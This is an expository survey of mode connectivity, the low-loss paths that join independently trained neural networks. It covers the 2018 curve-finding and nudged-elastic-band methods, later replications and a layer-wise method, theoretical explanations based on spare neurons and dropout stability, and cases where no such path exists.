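Low-loss paths join independently trained networks of most kinds that researchers have tested, but the paths are curved and can be hard to find. Two groups independently discovered them in early 2018, in image classifiers with up to 164 layers. Until then, separate training runs had seemed to end in separate valleys, because the loss is usually high on the straight line between two trained networks.

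*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier hints of low-loss paths between trained networks. Ballard and colleagues found high barriers between the minima of a network with three hidden neurons, and the barriers disappeared when they added more neurons. Freeman and Bruna found paths without large barriers between networks trained on handwritten digits and on next-word prediction, but had less success with CIFAR-10.

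### Training a path instead of a network

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, turned the search for a path into an ordinary training problem. They trained two networks, θ_A and θ_B, from different random starting weights and then kept both fixed. A third weight setting p, the bend, determines the shape of the path between them. One option is a quadratic Bezier curve:

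(1 − t)²θ_A + 2t(1 − t)p + t²θ_B

As t goes from 0 to 1, this curve leaves θ_A, is pulled toward p without reaching it, and ends at θ_B. The other option is a chain of two straight segments that meet at p. The procedure for the Bezier curve is as follows:

1. Place p halfway along the straight line between the two networks.
2. Choose a random t between 0 and 1 and compute the weights at that point of the curve.
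3. Compute the loss of this network on a batch of training examples, and its gradient.
4. Multiply the gradient by 2t(1 − t), which is the share of p in the formula, and move p a small step against it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the average loss along the curve stops falling.

One pass through the training data usually takes less than 50% longer than in ordinary training.

The earlier toy loss ½(aw − 1)² illustrates the procedure. On the straight line from (2, ½) to (½, 2), the loss rises to 0.16. The bend starts at the midpoint of this line, (1.25, 1.25). If the first random t is ½, the gradient of the loss at that point of the curve is (0.70, 0.70), and a descent step of size 0.1 using half of this gradient moves the bend to about (1.215, 1.215). Once the bend reaches (0.75, 0.75), the loss stays below 0.0002 along the whole curve.

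Garipov and colleagues applied this to VGG-16, a plain convolutional network, and to several ResNets, which have skip connections around every few layers. CIFAR-100 is a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes instead of 10. These are the highest test errors they measured:

| Network and data | Endpoints | Straight line | Bezier curve | One-bend chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 90% | 7.0% | 7.3% |
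| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 80% | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 66.6% | 4.8% | 10.4% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.9% | 99% | 31.2% | 30.9% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% | 26.1% |

Random guessing gives an error of 90% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on CIFAR-100, so the worst VGG-16 networks on the straight lines are no better than guessing. The training loss follows the same pattern. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, it is 0.04 at the endpoints, 2.57 at the worst point of the straight line, and never above 0.04 on the Bezier curve. The Wide ResNet's test error of 10.4% is an exception, since the training loss on that chain never exceeds 0.037.

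The method also worked for a recurrent network that predicts the next word of a text. Its test perplexity was 79 at the endpoints, which corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 79 equally likely words. Perplexity rose to 616 on the straight line but only to 84 on the Bezier curve.

Most of the Bezier curves were only 1.5 to 2.1 times as long as the straight line between the networks. The same two networks can also be joined by more than one path. Two chains between one pair of VGG-16 networks had their bends 29.6 apart, while the networks were 50 apart.

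### Why the loss matters and not only the accuracy

Garipov and colleagues point out that it is easy to find a path along which accuracy stays high. Multiplying all the weight matrices of a plain n-layer ReLU network by a positive number s, and the biases in layer i by sⁱ, multiplies every output by sⁿ. The largest output is still the largest, so the network assigns every image to the same class as before.

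We can therefore shrink network A almost to zero, pass through the origin, and grow network B from there. Every network on this path, except the one at the origin, is as accurate as one of the endpoints. But when the outputs are close to zero, the network gives all ten classes nearly equal probability, and the cross-entropy loss rises to about log 10, or 2.3, which is the loss of an untrained network. Such a path exists between any two plain ReLU networks of the same shape, so we can't learn anything from it about how training works. A path with low loss throughout is much harder to find.

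### Looking for the lowest pass

Garipov and colleagues minimized the average loss along a path. Draxler and colleagues tried to minimize the highest loss, which determines the barrier. They used the nudged elastic band, a method chemists use to find how a group of atoms gets from one stable arrangement to another.

The band is a chain of networks, called pivots, with its two ends fixed at the trained networks. One can connect neighbouring pivots with springs and let each pivot move towards lower loss, but weak springs let the pivots slide away from the highest-loss part of the path, which matters most. Stiff springs pull the band straight, so it cuts corners through regions of higher loss.

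The "nudge" avoids both problems by restricting the two forces. The gradient of the loss moves each pivot only at right angles to the path, so no pivot can slide down along it. The springs act only along the path, keeping the pivots evenly spaced without pulling the band straight. Draxler and colleagues simplified this by dropping the springs and respacing the pivots at every step.

An automated version, AutoNEB, starts with few pivots. After each of 14 rounds of optimization, it measures the loss at nine points between each pair of neighbouring pivots and inserts a new pivot where the loss is well above a straight-line estimate.

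A single search can still end on a path that is unnecessarily high. But paths can be joined end to end, and the highest loss on the combined path is the larger of the two original maxima. If L* is the highest loss on the best possible path and L is the highest loss on a path already found, then

L*(A, C) ≤ max{L(A, B), L(B, C)}

Suppose the loss peaks at 0.01 on a path from A to B and at 0.03 on a path from B to C. Joining them gives a path from A to C on which the loss never exceeds 0.03, even if a direct search from A to C found no path with a peak below 0.5.

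Draxler and colleagues trained ten networks of each architecture. That gives 45 pairs, but nine low-loss paths are enough to connect all ten networks. The team first connected one network to the other nine, then repeatedly removed the worst path and searched for a better one between the two groups it had connected.

The table shows some of their results. "Minima" is the average training loss of the trained networks, and "path" is the highest loss on each remaining path, averaged over those paths. CNN-12 has one convolutional layer with 12 channels, and CNN-48×3 has three layers with 48 channels each. In a DenseNet, each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers directly.

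| Architecture | CIFAR-10, minima | CIFAR-10, path | CIFAR-100, minima | CIFAR-100, path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-12 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 1.617 | 1.903 |
| CNN-96 | 0.332 | 0.390 | 1.055 | 1.330 |
| CNN-48×3 | 0.092 | 0.116 | 0.439 | 0.612 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.353 | 0.544 |
| ResNet-44 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.075 | 0.212 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.298 |
| DenseNet-40 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.081 |
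| DenseNet-100 | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.022 |

On CIFAR-10, the loss rises very little along the paths between deep networks, compared with an untrained network's loss of 2.3. Paths between the small CNNs still have loss barriers of up to about 0.1. These barrier heights are upper bounds, since a better search might find paths with lower loss.

Draxler and colleagues concluded that barriers shrink as networks get wider and especially deeper. That describes the overall trend, but the "essentially no barriers" of their title is generous for ResNets on CIFAR-100. The barrier for ResNet-56 is about 0.26, higher than for ResNet-20 and not far below the 0.29 for CNN-12. During training, the loss of ResNet-56 fell below the highest loss on its paths after 71 of 136 epochs (passes through the training data), so by this measure the worst network on a path is comparable to a half-trained one. That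 network still classifies well, with a test error of 32.4% compared with 30.3% at the minima. The title fits DenseNet-100 better, because its training loss fell below the highest loss on its paths only after 205 of 266 epochs.

### From paths to volumes

Draxler and colleagues conjectured that all the trained networks lie in one connected region of low loss. A path covers only a one-dimensional part of such a region. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) looked for parts with two or more dimensions, in the form of simplexes (triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts).

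They kept the trained networks fixed as corners and added connecting points one at a time. To train a connecting point, they sampled five networks at random from inside the simplexes at each step and lowered their average loss. They also added a small term that favored a larger volume, because otherwise the simplexes could become very thin.

Two trained networks and three connecting points form two tetrahedra that share a face. A low-loss path between the two networks can bend at any point on that face. Benton and colleagues also joined four VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-100 through three connecting points, and seven trained on CIFAR-10 through nine connecting points.

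To estimate the dimension of the region, they kept adding connecting points between two VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10. At the eleventh point, the volume of the simplexes fell from a maximum of about 10⁵ to about 10⁻⁴, so they concluded that the region has at least ten dimensions. All the networks they sampled from these simplexes had a training accuracy above 98%.

Ten dimensions is not many, since rescaling symmetry alone gives a ReLU network roughly one direction per hidden neuron along which its output does not change. The more informative result is that flat-sided solids fit inside the low-loss region and can join several networks at once.

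### Did the 2018 methods really work?

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, argue that neither method from 2018 reliably connects independently trained networks.

Tian and colleagues' objection to Garipov and colleagues starts with the training script released with that paper, which gives every network the same starting weights unless the user changes the random seed. When Tian and colleagues ran the script twice with the default seed, the two VGG-16 networks were closely related, with cosine similarities between corresponding layers ranging from 0.45 to 0.98 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). With different seeds, the similarity was below 0.08 in every layer. They then ran the curve-finding method on this second pair, and the training loss on the path exceeded 1.15.

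This doesn't show that the published results came from related networks. Garipov and colleagues say their endpoints had different random initializations, and they ran their curve experiments in TensorFlow, whereas the script uses PyTorch. The flaw is more worrying for later work that used the script without changing the seed. The failed rerun is a more direct objection, but it covers only one pair of networks.

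Tian and colleagues also ran AutoNEB four times on ResNet-20 with the standard settings. The highest losses on the paths were 0.519, 0.542, 1.541 and 1.648, compared with the 0.032 that Draxler and colleagues reported. With faster settings, the highest losses ranged from 1.24 to 4.2, so some paths passed through networks much worse than untrained ones.

The two sets of numbers conflict less than they appear to, because the 0.032 is an average over the nine best links among ten networks, taken after the search had replaced bad paths, while the reruns were single attempts. Draxler and colleagues needed nine good paths from at most 45 searches. If one search in five succeeds, four in a row will fail about 41% of the time. AutoNEB may therefore have found real low-loss paths in 2018 and still be unreliable for any given pair.

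### Moving one layer at a time

The method that Tian and colleagues propose doesn't optimize a whole path at once. It walks from network A toward network B and repairs the network after every step:

1. Move the selected layers slightly toward B, for example by a thousandth of the remaining distance.
2. Rescale each layer so that its weights have the same variance as before.
3. Train the network briefly, until its loss falls below a chosen threshold or a limit on the number of training steps is reached.
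4. Rescale again, and return to step 1.

The rescaling is necessary because the layer weights of independently trained networks are almost perpendicular. The average of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 71% as long as either one, so plain averaging would shrink the weights. Without the rescaling, the highest loss on a ResNet-18 path rose from 0.04 to about 0.2.

The choice of which layers to move matters most. In deep networks, the method usually moves the layers nearest the input first and gradually adds later ones until all layers move together. When Tian and colleagues moved all layers of ResNet-18 together from the start, the walk hit a barrier and stopped making progress.

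They repeated the full procedure at least ten times, with different pairs of networks, for three architectures on CIFAR-10: ResNet-18, a convolutional network called DLA, and a compact transformer called CCT. The training loss stayed below 0.1 along every resulting path. With more computation and tuning, they produced a ResNet-18 path along which the loss stayed below 0.006.

They also report successful paths for VGG-11, DenseNet, EfficientNet, MobileNet, RegNet and ShuffleNet on CIFAR-10. The tests on CIFAR-100 and a ten-class version of ImageNet were smaller, with three pairs for some architectures and only one for the rest.

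Tian and colleagues also compared the layer-wise method directly with AutoNEB on three compact transformers picked from nearly 40 trained networks. AutoNEB joined the first to the second, with a highest loss of 0.58 along the path, but failed to join the first to the third. The layer-wise method joined the first to the third with a loss below 0.3. Tian and colleagues chose the three networks deliberately, so the comparison shows that the layer-wise method can succeed where AutoNEB fails, but not how often it does.

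Another procedure gradually shrinks a network's weights while training keeps the loss low. Tian and colleagues combined the two procedures to connect networks trained with different learning rates and weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Garipov and colleagues had already mentioned a follow-up in which Gotmare and colleagues used Garipov's curves for networks trained with different settings.

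The layer-wise method has three drawbacks:

- It is expensive. A ResNet-18 path took 21 hours on an H100 graphics processor and required the equivalent of at least 3,584 passes through the training data. Training one of the endpoints took 30.
- It produces a sequence of separate networks instead of a continuous curve. Tian and colleagues checked 50 points between each pair of consecutive networks on one transformer path and found no hidden barriers.
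- It keeps only the training loss low. On the ResNet-18 paths, the test loss rose along the way.

### Beyond image classifiers

Almost all the evidence up to 2025 came from networks that classify small images. Researchers have since tested several other kinds of networks, usually with very few pairs of each.

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, applied the layer-wise method to a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 97. The training loss stayed below 0.0015 and the accuracy above 99.85%, with little variation over ten repetitions. They conjecture that all weight settings with a loss below 0.0015 form a single connected region. Ten successes are weak support for this, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%. The repetitions also tested only networks that training finds, and there may be other low-loss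 networks that it never reaches.

In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) tested one pair of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and one pair of contrastive models, which learn to match photographs with captions. AutoNEB found no low-loss path for either pair. The highest training loss along the path was 0.17 for the diffusion pair and 6.69 for the contrastive pair. Training accuracy at the worst point on the contrastive path was 5%.

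An adapted layer-wise method kept one loss below 0.04 and the other at about 0.09, and the contrastive model's accuracy never fell below 95%. The adaptation changed the order in which the method handled the layers. In the diffusion model, whose early and late layers are linked in pairs, it started with the outermost pairs and worked inward. In the contrastive model, it alternated between the image and text parts.

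The choice of optimizer seems to have mattered more than the order in which the layers were moved. Moving them from input to output raised the average loss by 0.002, but using SGD instead of Adam in the repair steps could multiply the contrastive model's loss by about 100. The searches took 59 and 77 hours.

These paths end near the second network but don't quite reach it. For the diffusion model, Yao and colleagues measured the loss along a straight line across a remaining gap, and it reached only 0.038. The model generally generates worse images between the endpoints, even though the training loss hardly changes.

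In *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026) applied the older curve-finding method to networks that learn to satisfy a differential equation instead of fitting data. Each network had two hidden layers of 20 neurons and fewer than 500 weights. They turned the equation into a loss in two ways and trained one pair of networks with each. For both pairs, the loss rose to a high barrier along the straight line between the networks but stayed flat along a Bezier curve. Small networks can therefore have low-loss paths too, at least on a simple task like this one, where the loss depended on the network's behaviour at only 100 points.

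### Networks trained with different optimizers

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, studied small GPT-2-style language models with about 30 or 50 million weights. They trained some with AdamW, a standard optimizer, and others with Muon, a newer one that makes each update about equally strong in many directions. Before looking for a path between two networks, they aligned the networks' neurons, so each path ends at an equivalent copy of the second network.

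On five text datasets, the average barrier on the straight line after alignment ranged from 0.26 to 0.45 for pairs trained with AdamW and from 0.18 to 0.43 for pairs trained with Muon. A path with one trained bend reduced this to 0.04 to 0.06 for AdamW and 0.01 to 0.06 for Muon. The barriers are measured in loss on held-out text, and each average covers five random seeds.

A bent path also joined a model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon. The losses at the ends were 3.51 and 3.48, and the highest measured loss along the path was 3.55. These models are tiny by current standards, so it remains open whether the same holds for the language models people use.

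Zhang and colleagues also proved that in a small enough network, the choice of optimizer can separate solutions completely. Their example has two hidden neurons without biases, and inputs in opposite pairs, x and −x, with nonzero targets. A neuron without a bias can be active on only one input of each pair, so to fit both targets, one neuron must be active on x and the other on −x.

For the neurons to swap inputs within a pair, one of them has to pass through a position where it is inactive on both inputs. The other is still active on at most one, so the network wrongly outputs zero for at least one input. Each way of dividing up the inputs therefore belongs to a separate piece of the zero-loss set.

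AdamW and Muon favour different solutions because they limit the size of the weights in different ways. For some datasets and weight decay settings, these limits put the AdamW solutions and the Muon solutions in different pieces. Every path between them then reaches a squared loss, summed over the examples, of at least ½. No search method could therefore find a low-loss path between them in this network.

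## Why do low-loss paths exist?

The best-supported explanation is that trained networks have more neurons than they need. A neuron that doesn't affect the output can change without affecting the loss, so a path can use such neurons to build the second network alongside the first, then gradually shift the output from the first to the second. Most of the proofs below use a version of this construction.

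### A third neuron joins two solutions

The earlier problem has two perpendicular unit teacher vectors, v₁ and v₂, and a student with two neurons. Its two perfect solutions, (v₁, v₂) and (v₂, v₁), are isolated points, so the loss must rise along every path between them. On the straight line, the barrier is exactly ½(½ − 1/π), or about 0.091.

With a third neuron, three straight moves lead from one solution to the other:

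1. **(v₁, v₂, 0) to (v₁, 0, v₂).** Along the way, the last two neurons are (1 − t)v₂ and tv₂. These are the two pieces of a split neuron, so their outputs always add up to max(0, v₂·x).
2. **(v₁, 0, v₂) to (0, v₁, v₂).** The second neuron takes over v₁ from the first in the same way.
3. **(0, v₁, v₂) to (v₂, v₁, 0).** The first neuron takes over v₂ from the third.

The student computes the same function throughout, so the loss stays at zero. Any other neuron's weights can be moved into the spare neuron, which leaves that neuron spare for the next move. One extra neuron is therefore enough to reach every ordering, however many teacher vectors there are.

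Lin, Li and Wu (2024), in *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes*, found all the perfect solutions for any number of orthonormal teacher vectors. Every student neuron is either zero or a positive multiple of a single teacher vector, and the multiples of each teacher vector add up to 1. To prove this, they compared the student and the teacher on well-chosen inputs:

- On the input vⱼ the teacher outputs 1, and on −vⱼ it outputs 0. The student neurons' components along vⱼ therefore can't be negative, and they add up to 1.
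- Suppose one neuron has positive components along both v₁ and v₂. Tilt the input slightly from v₁ toward −v₂. The teacher's v₂ neuron stays silent, but the student's mixed neuron loses some output, and no other neuron makes up for it. The student's output is then too low, so it isn't a perfect solution.

They also found that a straight line between two perfect solutions stays at zero loss unless some neuron follows one teacher vector in the first solution and a different one in the second. A neuron that is zero in either solution doesn't raise the loss. With four neurons, two zero-loss segments can therefore swap v₁ and v₂, going from (v₁, v₂, 0, 0) to (0, 0, v₁, v₂) and then to (v₂, v₁, 0, 0).

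### One spare neuron per layer

Other activation functions don't scale as ReLU does, but a spare neuron still helps if the output weights can change. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, used this to swap a working neuron with a spare one whose output weight is zero:

1. Change the spare neuron's incoming weights until they equal the working neuron's.
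2. Shift the output weight from the working neuron to its twin, keeping the sum constant.
3. The original neuron is now idle, so give it the incoming weights that the spare one had at the start.

They proved the general result for smooth activation functions. If the narrowest network that can reach zero loss has only one zero-loss solution, apart from reorderings of its neurons, then adding one neuron to each hidden layer joins all the reordered copies into a single connected set of zero loss. For example, with one hidden layer and a minimal width of 20, 20! isolated points become part of one connected set when the network has 21 neurons. The set is made of flat pieces that intersect. Placing a three-neuron solution in a four-neuron network gives 60 pieces. One neuron has zero output weight in 24 of them, and two neurons have the same incoming weights in the other 36.

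For some smooth activation functions, and with data covering the whole input space, this connected set contains every perfect solution. Şimşek and colleagues checked this in 2021 with a four-neuron teacher and 50 students of ten neurons each. All 50 students reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of their 500 neurons was either a copy of a teacher neuron or part of a group that contributed nothing to the output.

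A connected set of solutions can still be hard to reach. Students with five neurons found a perfect solution from only some of 50 random starts, whereas students with 45 neurons always did. Similarly, in the Gaussian ReLU problem with 17 teacher neurons and 18 student neurons, all perfect solutions are connected, yet about two in five of the runs that Huang and colleagues counted failed to reach one.

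The theorem also covers only paths between copies of a single solution. Networks trained on real data from different starting points generally compute different functions, so paths between them need another explanation.

### One valley instead of several

In overparameterized networks, the set of global minima often has many dimensions, as Zhao and colleagues note, but this alone doesn't make it connected. The toy loss ½(aw − 1)², for example, has two separate low-loss regions. Adding a second neuron changes the loss to ½(a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ − 1)² and connects the two regions. If (a₁, a₂) and (w₁, w₂) both equal (cos s, sin s), the loss is zero for every s, so increasing s from 0 to π traces a zero-loss path from a₁ = w₁ = 1 to a₁ = w₁ = −1.

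When every sublevel set is connected, the networks with loss at or below any given level form a single region. Any two networks can then be joined by a path whose loss exceeds the higher of their two losses by at most an arbitrarily small amount. This property is stronger than having no spurious valleys, which still allows several separate valleys that all reach the global minimum.

Freeman and Bruna (2016), in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, proved an approximate version for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their loss is the population loss plus a penalty on the sizes of the output weights. Between any two networks A and B with loss at most λ, there is a path whose loss never exceeds the larger of λ and a value ε that depends on the width. The path has six parts:

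1. Keep A's hidden neurons fixed and move the output weights to their best values. The loss is convex in the output weights, so it can't rise above its value at the ends of this move.
2. Free a few neurons by handing their work to others that point in almost the same direction. In a wide enough network, some neurons must be close together. The loss may rise slightly here, depending on the angle between them.
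3. Turn the freed neurons into the best small network of that size, and shift all the output weight to them.
4. From this small network, carry out parts 3, 2 and 1 in reverse for B, which makes six parts in total.

As the width n grows, the extra height shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where d is the input dimension. This is very slow in high dimensions because neurons can point in so many directions. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, halving this bound would take 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) times as many neurons.

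Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, replaced this dependence on the input dimension with one on the number of training examples, N. If the first hidden layer has at least 2N neurons, the later layers get steadily narrower and the activation function is leaky ReLU, every sublevel set is connected. The result holds for any convex loss and any distinct inputs. With one hidden layer, the proof goes roughly like this:

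1. Adjust each network, without changing its outputs on the data, until N of its hidden neurons can together produce any outputs on the N examples.
2. In A, let these N neurons do all the work. At least N others are now free and can take on incoming weights from B.
3. Shift the work to those neurons, again without changing the outputs on the data, and use the neurons this frees to copy the rest of B's hidden layer.
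4. The two networks now differ only in their output weights, so a straight line finishes the path.

For deeper networks, Nguyen also used the invertibility of leaky ReLU to work backward from a desired output to suitable weights. Plain ReLU discards negative values, so the theorem for it requires at least 2N neurons in every hidden layer.

*A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2021) lowered the required width of the wide layer from 2N to N + 1 neurons and showed that sublevel sets can be disconnected when the layer has only N. Adding one neuron can therefore join several valleys into one, as in the toy problem, where N is 1.

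For CIFAR-10, N + 1 is 50,001. These theorems require such large widths partly because they have to hold for every setting of the weights, including ones that training would never produce. Nguyen's theorem also doesn't directly cover the convolutional networks in which researchers found the 2018 paths.

### Networks that can lose half their neurons

In *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019) looked instead for a property of the networks that training produces. They call a network dropout-stable if we can switch off a suitable half of the neurons in each hidden layer and rescale the rest without raising the loss by more than a small amount ε. The name comes from dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step.

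For the teacher vectors v₁ and v₂, the student (½v₁, ½v₁, ½v₂, ½v₂) is dropout-stable with ε = 0. Switching off the second and fourth neurons and doubling the others gives (v₁, 0, v₂, 0), which still has zero loss. Switching off the first two instead would remove v₁ and raise the loss, but the definition only requires that some half of the neurons can be switched off without raising it.

Kuditipudi and colleagues proved that any two dropout-stable ReLU networks are joined by a path on which the loss never rises more than ε above the higher endpoint. With one hidden layer, the path from A to B is as follows:

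1. Move A's output weights in a straight line until only its good half is in use. By convexity, the loss rises by at most ε.
2. Give the idle neurons the incoming weights of B's good half. This has no effect on the output.
3. Move the output weights in a straight line from A's good half to B's. By convexity, the loss stays at or below the higher of its values at the two ends.
4. A's neurons are now idle. Use them as spare places to move B's neurons into their original positions, as in the three-neuron example.
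5. Restore the rest of B by reversing step 1.

For deep networks, the proof builds the path from the same two kinds of move: changing idle neurons and moving the output weights along a straight line. It starts at the last hidden layer and works backward, so the number of segments in the path grows in proportion to the depth.

Under the stronger assumption that noise added in one layer has little effect on later layers, a path with ten segments is enough at any depth. A and B can also free fewer than half their neurons if a much narrower network can do the task. They only need enough free neurons to hold that network, and the path can pass through it.

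The 2019 experiments partly support these assumptions. Kuditipudi and colleagues removed filters from MNIST networks with three convolutional layers of 32 filters. The networks were fairly stable, even though they had been trained without dropout. For each removal rate, the researchers tried 20 random choices of filters and kept the best. Networks only a few filters wide also reached a low loss, so there was a narrow network for the path to pass through.

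On CIFAR-10, a path with fairly low loss joined two VGG-11 networks trained with dropout. On the straight line between them, the loss rose to 2.34 and accuracy fell to 10%. This is an easier test because training with dropout favours the property the theorem needs. VGG-11 networks trained without dropout had similar noise stability in all but the first few layers.

### Why training leaves neurons to spare

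Shevchenko and Mondelli (2019), in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that SGD makes wide networks dropout-stable under certain conditions. In their one-hidden-layer model, the output is an average over the n neurons instead of a sum:

f(x) = (1/n) (a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x))

Here σ is a smooth activation function. A neuron's gradient depends on the other neurons only through f(x). When n is large, no single neuron affects this average much, and the randomness in the starting weights mostly cancels out. Each neuron therefore moves almost independently of the others, and all follow the same rule. After training, they resemble independent draws from a single distribution.

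Half of the neurons are then a smaller sample from that distribution, so their average output is nearly the same, just as half of the answers to a large opinion poll usually give nearly the same result as all of them. If m neurons remain, the loss changes by at most about a constant times √(log m/m), plus a term that vanishes for small step sizes. This bound hardly depends on the total number of neurons.

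Combining this with the path construction of Kuditipudi and colleagues gives a seven-segment path between any two such SGD solutions. The loss along the path rises by at most about a constant times √(log n/n), so going from 3,200 to 12,800 neurons roughly halves the bound. The two networks can have different starting distributions, training examples and training times.

The theorem has some substantial restrictions:

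- SGD uses each example only once, with squared loss and small steps.
- The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the cube of the training time (the step size times the number of steps).
- For deeper networks, the first and last layers keep their random starting weights, and the width has to be large compared with the input dimension.

Shevchenko and Mondelli's own experiments were less restricted. They trained all layers of ReLU networks with cross-entropy loss, then removed half of the neurons from each hidden layer. With 3,200 neurons per layer, the test error of a two-layer network on MNIST rose from under 2% to about 3%. For a three-layer CIFAR-10 network that took features from a pretrained VGG-16 as input, test error rose from under 14% to under 16%.

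In every experiment, removing neurons reduced performance less as the network got wider, but the drop was larger for deeper networks. With 12,800 neurons per layer, the drop was 0.35 percentage points for two layers on MNIST and still 3.6 points for four layers on CIFAR-10.

Dropout stability therefore explains well why wide, shallow networks have low-loss paths, but it is a less satisfying explanation for deep networks of ordinary width. In their 2026 searches, Tian and colleagues found very flat paths in such deep networks. A path that first switches off half of every layer might be much higher than these, and the theorem only gives an upper limit on the height of the best path.

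### Many solutions around one centre

The bend in a low-loss path between two networks can sometimes connect more than two. Lin and colleagues call this star-shaped connectivity, in which one solution, the centre, has a low-loss straight line to each of the others.

In the problem with orthonormal teacher vectors, a centre for two solutions is easy to build if, for every teacher vector, the same neuron follows it in both solutions. In the centre, that neuron equals the teacher vector and all remaining neurons are zero. Such neurons are likely to exist when the student is wide. With ten teacher neurons, the bound of Lin and colleagues guarantees a centre for two random perfect solutions with 95% probability at about 550 student neurons. The same guarantee takes about 5,300 neurons for three solutions, and roughly ten times as many for each further solution. Paths with more bends need far fewer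 neurons, since 19 are enough to join any two solutions by at most four segments.

Deep linear networks also have centres for almost all sets of solutions if they are wide enough, but there are exceptions. One occurs with the loss ½(a·w − 1)², where a and w are vectors and there are four hidden neurons. Two solutions are a = w = (1, 0, 0, 0) and a = w = (−1, 0, 0, 0). A centre (a*, w*) would need a zero-loss line to each, but the first line requires the first entries of a* and w* to add up to 2 and the second requires them to add up to −2, so these two solutions have no centre.

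Lin and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 on practical networks. They trained five networks for each task, then trained a centre to minimize the average loss on the straight lines to all five. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the highest loss on the direct line between two networks averaged 6.21, but on the path through the centre it was 0.005. For ResNet-34, the values were 3.28 and 0.010.

With an added penalty on length, the paths through a bend were only 5.1% longer than the direct lines for VGG-16 and 0.3% longer for ResNet-18, both on CIFAR-10. If the bend in the ResNet-18 path is halfway along, it lies off the straight line by only about 4% of the distance between the networks. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the landscape is close to convex in some sense. That seems too strong, because a convex loss would have no barrier on the direct line.

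A centre trained to suit five particular networks may not suit a sixth. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (Sonthalia, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2024) conjectures more boldly that, for wide enough networks, a single centre has low-loss lines to all the solutions SGD can reach, if we can first reorder those solutions' neurons.

The three-neuron student shows why this could hold even when direct lines fail. However we reorder the neurons of the solutions (½v₁, ½v₁, v₂) and (v₁, ½v₂, ½v₂), at least one neuron has to change from the direction of v₁ to that of v₂, and the loss at the midpoint is at least 0.0057. But (v₁, v₂, 0) has a zero-loss line to a reordered copy of each solution. When the teacher vectors are orthonormal, the same kind of centre, made up of the teacher vectors followed by zeros, works for every perfect solution at any width. Each solution has at least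 one neuron for every teacher vector, so we can reorder its neurons to match the centre.

Sonthalia and colleagues trained centres for practical networks and tested them on networks that had played no part in the training. For the ResNet-18 experiments on CIFAR, they used 50 networks to train the centre and five to test it. These are some of the loss barriers on the training data, after reordering:

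| Network and data | Two ordinary networks | Centre and a new network |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.383 | 0.078 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 1.281 | 0.336 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.634 | 1.729 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 2.905 | 0.756 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 5.948 | 2.794 |

The centres are better connected than ordinary networks, and using more networks to train them lowered the barriers further. But a barrier of 2.794 is not low, and the ImageNet centre was a worse solution than an ordinary network, with a training loss of 1.380 compared with 0.711. The results are compatible with the conjecture for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but support it much less on harder tasks. Better training or better reordering might reduce the remaining barriers.

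### Global minima that no path joins

When a network has only as many neurons as its task requires, its solutions can have no low-loss path between them. Freeman and Bruna checked their path-finding method on such a case. A network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and two outputs had to map three points in the plane to one another in a cycle, which generally requires all 12 of its weights. The method failed to connect a trained network to a copy with two hidden neurons swapped. A failed search doesn't prove that no path exists, but Freeman and Bruna had predicted this failure on theoretical grounds.

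Having more neurons than the teacher doesn't always connect the student's global minima, either. Kuditipudi and colleagues proved that for any student width, there is a dataset labelled by a two-neuron teacher for which some of the student's global minima are disconnected. This is consistent with Nguyen's theorem, which requires the width to grow with the number of examples, because here the dataset is chosen after the width. It is also consistent with the result of Şimşek and colleagues, because a wide student can fit the labels on a finite dataset without computing the same function as the teacher, and so can have global minima that are not expanded copies of the teacher.

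If two global minima are disconnected, at least one of them is not dropout-stable with ε = 0, since otherwise the path construction would join them. The counterexample doesn't show that gradient descent ever reaches such solutions. Kuditipudi and colleagues concluded that an explanation of mode connectivity must rely on properties of the solutions that training finds, because connectivity doesn't hold for all global minima.

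## When does the loss stay low on a straight line between two networks?

The loss is usually high on the straight line between two networks trained from different random weights, even when a curved low-loss path joins them. The main exceptions are networks much wider than usual, where reordering the neurons of one network can keep the loss low along the line, and small transformers, where this requires rotations as well as reordering. When two networks share the first part of their training, the loss on the line between them is often low without any reordering.

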